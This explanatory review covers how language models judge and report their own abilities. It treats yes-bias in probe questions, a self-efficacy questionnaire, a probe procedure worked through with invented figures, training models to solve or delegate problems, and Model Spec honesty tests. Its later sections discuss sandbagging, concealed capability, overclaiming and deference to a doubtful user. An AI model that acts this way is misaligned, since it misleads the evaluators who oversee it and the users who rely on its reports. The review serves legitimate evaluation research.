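A consistent model would answer yes to either "Do you agree?" or "Do you disagree?" but not both, so half of its answers to the two questions would be yes. For four of the five models, yes made up 60% or more of the answers, which suggests a bias towards yes. The share was 43% to 67% in German and 53% to 81% in Polish. Some of these answers may be mistakes, because a question like "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is confusing.

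The neutral wording also produced biased answers. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first label, "Cap", for 1,241 of 1,246 liability clauses, although only 623 contained a cap. When the question was yes/no, it answered yes 456 times and its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. In this task, much of the apparent bias towards "no" was a correction of the bias towards the first label.

The study is still evidence against treating every yes as a habit of agreeing. Mistral Small, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o said yes to only 37% or 38% of the plain yes/no questions, although the label was correct for about half of the items in the two largest English tasks. But Braun did not ask about ability, and a model may be more likely to say yes when a user seems to want help than when the question is about a contract.

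Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict the gap between "yes" and "no" wordings. This gap barely correlated from one model to another, so an evaluator has to measure this wording bias separately for each model.

### What a self-efficacy questionnaire measures

Jackson and colleagues used the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which has ten statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true"), so totals run from 10 to 40. Each model completed the scale without a task in some sessions, and in others after three mathematics questions, three common-sense questions or three summaries. The researchers gave no feedback on the tasks.

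The models' average total was 23.6, compared with 29.6 for people in earlier research. The totals did not follow performance. All ten models answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly, yet their totals after the mathematics ranged from 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31 for Grok 4. Because all the models scored perfectly on those questions, only the summaries could have shown a relationship between ratings and performance. Grok 4 also had the highest total after the summaries, but it was one of two models that missed details in texts other than the difficult medical note. Three summaries per model are weak evidence about any particular model.

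The ratings seem to depend heavily on how a model interprets the statements. Qwen3-30B scored 10, the lowest possible total, without a task and 30 after the mathematics. Its explanation for the low rating was that "effort" could not apply to it, while GPT-5 treated effort as a description of its own processing. Across the ten models, the statement about finding several solutions to a problem received between 34 and 37 points out of 40, while a statement about getting one's way against opposition received 11 or 12. A developer would probably train a chat model not to claim that it gets its way against opposition, however capable the model was.

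Even so, 95% of the ratings were identical when the researchers repeated the questionnaire three times. Getting the same answer every time does not show that the answer is accurate.

Jackson and colleagues then asked follow-up questions such as "Are you confident with your responses?" If the model changed its ratings, they asked again until it said it was certain. Sessions averaged 0.38 follow-ups. In sessions where models revised their ratings, the total fell by an average of 1.3 points. Gemma 3 27B's total fell the most, from 21 to 10 after three follow-ups. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed little certainty in several sessions but kept its ratings.

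The researchers suggest that the first ratings were slightly too high, but they acknowledge that the models may have been deferring to a user who seemed doubtful. Deference is at least as plausible, because the follow-ups contained no new information about the models' work. The researchers also had no measure of ability from which to calculate the correct total.

### A procedure for probe questions

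An evaluator can learn more from a probe question by asking it in several versions while the task stays the same. The following procedure combines precautions from these studies:

1. Fix the task, model version, system prompt, tools, reasoning setting, number of attempts and grading rule. Use the same settings for the questions and the attempts. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered one question with reasoning on and refused it with reasoning off.
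2. Write a basic question that states these conditions and asks about the outcome, such as "If you did this in one attempt, would the result pass the check?"
3. Add that no performance is wanted. Barkan and colleagues used the sentence "Please do not solve the problem".
4. Ask each question in a new conversation, and run the attempts in others. Otherwise the model may stand by its earlier answer, or judge work that it has already done.
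5. Write a reversed question by changing "pass" to "fail". This avoids the double negative in "Do you disagree that it would pass?"
6. Write a generic-subject question by changing "you" to "a capable AI system" and leaving everything else the same.
7. Prepare a harmless and a sensitive version of the task that seem equally difficult, and ask all the questions about both. The attempts will show whether they really are.
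8. Repeat every question and every attempt many times, and include a few paraphrases of each question. Braun tested only one prompt for each wording, so some of the differences may be peculiar to those prompts.
9. Run the attempts whatever the model answered, and count refusals separately from failures.

Small differences are often due to chance, so the number of repetitions matters. If two versions of a question each get a yes about half the time, the standard error of the difference between them is about 10 percentage points with 50 repetitions of each, and about 5 points with 200. A 10-point gap is therefore unconvincing with 50 repetitions but fairly good evidence with 200.

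The reversed question gives a simple measure of response bias. Let *s* be the share of yes answers when the question is whether the result would pass, and *f* the share when it is whether the result would fail. Consistent answers would make *s* + *f* equal to 1. If the model's readiness to say yes adds the same amount to both shares, then:

yes bias = (*s* + *f* − 1) / 2

adjusted share of yes answers = (*s* + 1 − *f*) / 2

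A negative yes bias means the model says no too readily. The table shows how to interpret each contrast when the answers change but performance does not.

| What the evaluator changes | What happens to the answers | Explanation it supports | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the statement that no performance is wanted | More yes answers, or the model starts the task | The model treats the question as a request | The model is offering extra help |
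| Asks about failing instead of passing | Yes to both questions, or no to both | A general readiness to say yes, or to say no | The model misreads one of the questions |
| Asks about a capable AI system instead of "you" | More or fewer yes answers | The model describes itself more favourably, or more modestly, than other systems | The model has some information about itself |
| Replaces a harmless topic with a sensitive one | Yes becomes no | Caution about the topic, expressed as inability | The model takes the question to be about permission |

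For the third contrast, the evaluator can compare both sets of answers with the model's attempts at the tasks. If the answers about "you" match the results better, the model may have information about itself. If they are only more favourable, self-presentation is the better explanation. If both versions get the same answers, a general belief about AI systems is enough to explain them.

### One task worked through with invented answers

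Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can translate a short Finnish leaflet into English. The evaluator has two leaflets of equal length and similar grammar, a harmless one on bicycle repair and a sensitive one on first aid for knife wounds. The model has no tools, gets one attempt and writes no hidden reasoning. A translation passes if a bilingual grader finds all ten of the leaflet's main facts in it and no serious errors.

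The basic question is "If you translated this leaflet in one attempt, would the translation pass the check?", followed by "Please do not translate it. I only want to know." The evaluator asks each version of the question 200 times per leaflet and also runs 200 translation attempts per leaflet. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Bicycle leaflet | Knife-wound leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the basic question | 90% | 52% |
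| Yes when the evaluator leaves out "Please do not translate it…" | 97% | 58% |
| Yes to "would the translation fail?" | 26% | 60% |
| Yes when the question is about a capable AI system | 88% | 86% |
| Attempts that pass | 62% | 60% |
| Attempts that the model refuses | 0% | 0% |

Each translation is more likely to pass than to fail, so if "yes" means "probably", it is the right answer for both leaflets. A model that estimated its chance of passing at 62% could correctly answer "yes" all 200 times, so the share of "yes" answers is not the model's estimate of its chances. The model's frequent "no" answers about the knife-wound leaflet are the result that needs explaining.

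Neither treating the question as a request nor response bias explains the gap between the two leaflets. Leaving out the instruction not to translate raises the share of yes answers by 7 points for the bicycle leaflet and 6 points for the knife-wound leaflet, and the 6-point difference could easily be chance. The bias toward yes is (0.90 + 0.26 − 1) / 2, or 8 points, for the bicycle leaflet and 6 points for the knife-wound leaflet. Adjusting for it gives shares of 82% and 46%, so most of the gap remains.

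The generic-subject question is more informative. Changing the topic to the knife-wound leaflet lowers yes answers by 38 points when the question is about "you", but by only 2 when it is about a capable AI system. The model does not treat the leaflet as harder for AI systems in general, and its own attempts pass about equally often on both topics. The best explanation is that the model is cautious about the topic when it describes itself. It does not consistently refuse the work, since it translated the leaflet every time the evaluator told it to.

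An evaluator who asked only the basic question about knife wounds would have seen answers split almost evenly, and could easily have wrongly attributed the split to the model's uncertainty about its ability in Finnish.

An evaluator who tests only one leaflet cannot tell whether the model's answers separate the leaflets it can translate from those it cannot. The evaluator needs to test many leaflets of varying difficulty to calculate *d′* and *c* for each wording.

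### Explanations that the contrasts cannot separate

Blandfort and Pawar list the points where a self-prediction can go wrong. The researcher may word the question badly or draw the wrong prediction from the reply. The model may misinterpret the question, lack information about itself, or misstate the information it has. The measured behaviour can also be unrepresentative or wrongly scored. The contrasts in the procedure mainly test how the model interprets the question and how it words its reply.

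Comparing wordings is much less useful when the answer is wrong in every version. A model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief may give the same reply as one that has learnt to conceal what it can do. As Blandfort and Pawar point out, a researcher can see when a model refuses to answer but cannot tell from an answer that it is a misreport. In the invented example, the model might say it cannot translate the knife-wound leaflet because it falsely believes its developer blocks such translations, or because a discouraging reply is more probable after a violent topic.

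A model that sandbags would defeat the procedure. If it recognised the evaluation, said it could not do the task and then deliberately failed every attempt, its answers would match its results, and the evaluator would record its "no" as correct. Repeating the questions and attempts would not help if the model behaved the same way each time.

The generic-subject question reveals little when a model's abilities are typical, as they were in Blandfort and Pawar's capability evaluation. A better test uses tasks on which the model's measured performance is unusually good or bad.

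If the model can use hidden reasoning, it may ignore the instruction and translate there first. The evaluator then also cannot tell whether the model's answer is a prediction or a judgement of a translation it has already made.

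## Training models to judge their own ability

Developers who want more reliable answers about ability can train a model on its own record of successes and failures. *Capability Self-Assessment* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train models to choose between solving a problem themselves (SELF-SOLVE) and passing it to a stronger model (DELEGATE). The paper first tested how models choose without this training.

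### The choice without training

The test had 490 mathematics problems: 300 school word problems, 100 competition-style problems and 90 from AIME, a difficult American competition. The models came from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. The prompt read "Choose SELF_SOLVE if you believe you can solve it by yourself"; DELEGATE was for problems that require "a more powerful model". Each model explained its reasoning before giving its decision. Separately, it attempted every problem once, including those it had chosen to delegate.

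Every model chose to solve more problems itself than it got right. Some almost never delegated. For example, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, delegated about ten problems or fewer but got only 69% right in a single attempt.

This gap alone does not prove that the models misjudged their abilities, because the prompt set no required chance of success. The researchers' later programming test is stronger evidence of misjudgment. On 60 hard problems, Qwen3-1.7B chose to solve every time but succeeded 8% of the time, so most of those choices were overclaims by any sensible cutoff.

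Pleasing a user is also a less likely explanation here, since the prompt gave the models an easy way to decline and nobody was hoping for a yes. The models could still have a habit of attempting any task they receive, because developers mostly train them to produce answers.

### How the training works

Yang and colleagues trained separate copies of each model for mathematics and for science, in four steps:

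1. The model attempts each training problem five times.
2. The researchers label the problem "solve" or "delegate" according to the results. In mathematics, one correct attempt is enough for "solve". In science, where the questions are multiple-choice and a guess may be right, the model needs at least three.
3. The model sees the problem again with the prompt about solving or delegating. It earns a reward of +1 if its decision matches the label and −1 if it does not.
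4. After training, the model attempts each test problem five more times, in case its ability has changed, and the researchers compare its decisions with these new results.

A mathematics problem that the model solves in only 20% of independent attempts still has about a 67% chance of getting the label "solve", although a user who reads only one reply will usually get a wrong answer. The model's decisions remained informative when the researchers scored them against single attempts.

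Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn more reward more likely. In the version used here, the model writes 16 responses to each problem, and the method compares each reward *R* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*R* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the right decision is "delegate", and the model chooses it in 4 of the 16 responses. The mean reward is −0.5. The four correct responses have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6, so training makes delegating more likely. But if the model chooses "solve" in all 16 responses, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from its mistake.

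The untrained Qwen3 models almost always made the same decision in all 16 responses to a problem. The researchers therefore began with a warm-up on problems where the responses included both decisions. For Qwen3-4B, only 183 of 2,260 training problems qualified. Without the warm-up, Qwen3-8B still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems after training.

The models also could not solve most of the qualifying problems. Between 62% and 70% had the label "delegate", compared with 20% to 34% of all training problems. The untrained models wavered more on problems they could not solve, which suggests they already had some useful information that their usual decision did not reflect.

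### How much the decisions improved

The main measure is *macro F1*. For each decision, *precision* is the share of the problems given that decision that deserved it, and *recall* is the share of the problems deserving it that received it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate". A model that always chooses "solve" gets zero for "delegate", so its macro F1 cannot exceed 0.5.

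The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. In the simplest version of fine-tuning, the answer was only the label. The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy each model kept in mathematics and science, respectively.

| Model | Macro F1 in mathematics, before and after reinforcement learning | Macro F1 in science, before and after | Accuracy kept, reinforcement learning | Accuracy kept, bare labels |
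|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 98.8% / 102.2% | 10.4% / 37.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 100.7% / 101.8% | 13.3% / 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 101.8% / 101.5% | 89.2% / 49.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.57 | 100.8% / 100.4% | 84.3% / 6.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 → 0.89 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 101.9% / 106.5% | 2.1% / 0.7% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 100.9% / 99.5% | 3.1% / 5.0% |

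After training on bare labels, the models retained an average of only 33.7% of their accuracy in mathematics and 19.9% in science. The training also made the labels outdated. As Qwen3-4B trained on science, its decisions increasingly agreed with the original labels but matched its current results less, so an evaluator still using the original labels would have recorded an improvement.

The paper's abstract attributes this damage to supervised fine-tuning in general, which is too broad. In a further comparison on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added parameters kept 99% to 100% of the models' accuracy. Its decisions were still worse than those from reinforcement learning, with a macro F1 in mathematics of 0.62 to 0.73, compared with 0.84 to 0.85.

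One result from another supervised method, which used explanations written by a larger model, shows that a model can choose "solve" at about the right rate yet be poor at telling which problems it can solve. After this training, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Choosing "solve" every time would have been right slightly more often. The figures imply that the model tried to solve about three in five of the problems it could not do, and delegated a similar number that it could have solved.

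### What the models learnt

Some of the improvement in mathematics could come from recognising the kind of problem. A model that delegates many competition problems and few school problems will often be right without judging any problem individually. To measure this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source, keeping the number delegated in each source the same. Qwen3-1.7B's macro F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.74. About 21 of the 27 points it gained in training could therefore come from how often it delegated problems from each source. The other 6 required telling apart problems within a source. Across the six models, shuffling lowered macro F1 by 3 to 10 points.

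The model might also have solved the problem while explaining its decision, since its explanations were long enough to work through an easy one. In a related check, the researchers asked some trained models to give the decision before the explanation. Macro F1 stayed at 0.80 for Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics and fell by four or five points in science. The decisions therefore depended little on the written explanation, at least in mathematics.

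Training in one subject partly transferred to the other. The study measured how well models' decisions separated solvable from unsolvable problems. In each subject, Qwen3 models trained on the other subject scored, on average, about two-thirds as high as those trained on the subject being tested.

Programming was a stricter test because neither training set included it. The table shows how often two models chose to solve problems at three difficulty levels, followed by how often they succeeded in a single attempt. Each level has 60 problems.

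| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 100% / 65% | 100% / 18% | 100% / 8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics | 95% / 67% | 32% / 12% | 11% / 8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 100% / 76% | 100% / 32% | 98% / 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on mathematics | 99% / 76% | 80% / 32% | 33% / 18% |

The trained models became much more selective, but they still chose to solve too often. On the full set of 722 programming problems, the gap between how often a model chose to solve and how often it succeeded fell from 44 to 25 percentage points for the smaller model, but only from 32 to 24 for the larger one. Part of the remaining gap may come from the mathematics label, which marks a problem as "solve" if the model succeeds once in five attempts.

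The programming test also gives some evidence that the models' decisions reflect their own ability in particular. The researchers measured how often each Qwen model and an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each problem in 32 attempts. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the Qwen models' decisions still correlated with their own success rates at 0.22 to 0.32. When they instead controlled for the Qwen models' own success rates, the decisions correlated with OLMoE's success rate at only 0.04 to 0.09. The trained models' decisions were also better than a rule that delegated the same number of problems by choosing those OLMoE solved least often.

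However, OLMoE is only one comparison model, and a closely related model or an average over many models would be a stricter control. A comparison within the Qwen3 family gave a less clear result. On mathematics, the trained 4B and 8B models each chose to solve about 89% of the problems, but their accuracy was about 82%. The 1.7B model chose to solve 78.5%, which is closer to the larger models' accuracy than the 89% they chose themselves. These are overall rates, so they don't show which model's decisions were better on individual problems.

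After this training, Qwen3-4B chose 73 mathematics problems to delegate to a much larger model, which raised the share of correct answers from 69% to 80%. Delegating 73 problems at random would have raised it to only 72%.

In science, however, attempting the questions was more informative than predicting the result. Untrained models answered each question three times, and the agreement between their answers served as a measure of confidence. This measure gave a macro F1 of 0.76 for Qwen3-4B and 0.71 for OLMo2-7B, compared with 0.64 and 0.69 for the trained models' decisions. An evaluator who can run each question three times may not need the model's prediction.

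### From a formal choice to a conversation

The study shows that training can link a model's choice between two defined options to its performance, but not that the same model would answer "Can you solve this?" more accurately in conversation. Training and testing used the same basic prompt, which did not allow for a polite acceptance. A user's question can also be a request, and the training gave the models no practice in telling the two apart.

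The researchers asked untrained models to say, yes or no, whether they could answer a problem correctly, without solving it. This was the closest they came to an ordinary ability question. They applied a cutoff, chosen on other questions, to the probability that the model gave to "yes". Macro F1 was between 0.52 and 0.63 for two models in the two subjects, while random decisions scored 0.46 to 0.50. The study reports no such result for the trained models. Asking them the same question would be a simple first test of whether the training carries over to other wordings.

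A fuller test would ask trained and untrained copies of the model "Can you do this?" in ordinary conversations, including some where the user clearly hopes for a yes. If the trained copy's formal decisions stayed accurate but its conversational answers did not, it would have learnt when to delegate without learning to say what it can do. Longer tasks also need a separate test, since the study used short problems with answers that a program could check, and five attempts at a large software project would take far more computation.

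### Written rules about honesty

Developers also try to improve models' statements through written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) outlines how the models in its products should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty" among the spec's rules. Both apply to claims about ability, but neither is enough to prevent an overclaim. A model that mistakenly believes it can do a task is not lying when it says yes, and it can express uncertainty in the right places only if it can tell which tasks it is likely to fail. OpenAI's rule that a refusal should include a brief statement of inability makes claims about ability even less reliable.

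OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tests how well the company's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7 using a short scoring guide, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the Spec. GPT-4o followed the Spec in 72% of conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of the increase may come from changes to the Spec after the older models were trained.

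These overall scores do not show how accurately the models describe their abilities. Even a score for that one rule would be very imprecise, because the test averages fewer than three conversations per point. Guo and Wolfe call the test a "low-resolution view" and limited it to text and mostly simple, everyday situations.

Grading is a larger obstacle. A grader that reads the conversation can check whether a model claims a tool that its instructions do not mention, but checking whether "Yes, I can fix this program" is true requires having the model try to fix it. In the self-assessment study, the reward depended on such attempts. No published test appears to check a developer's written rules on honesty in the same way.
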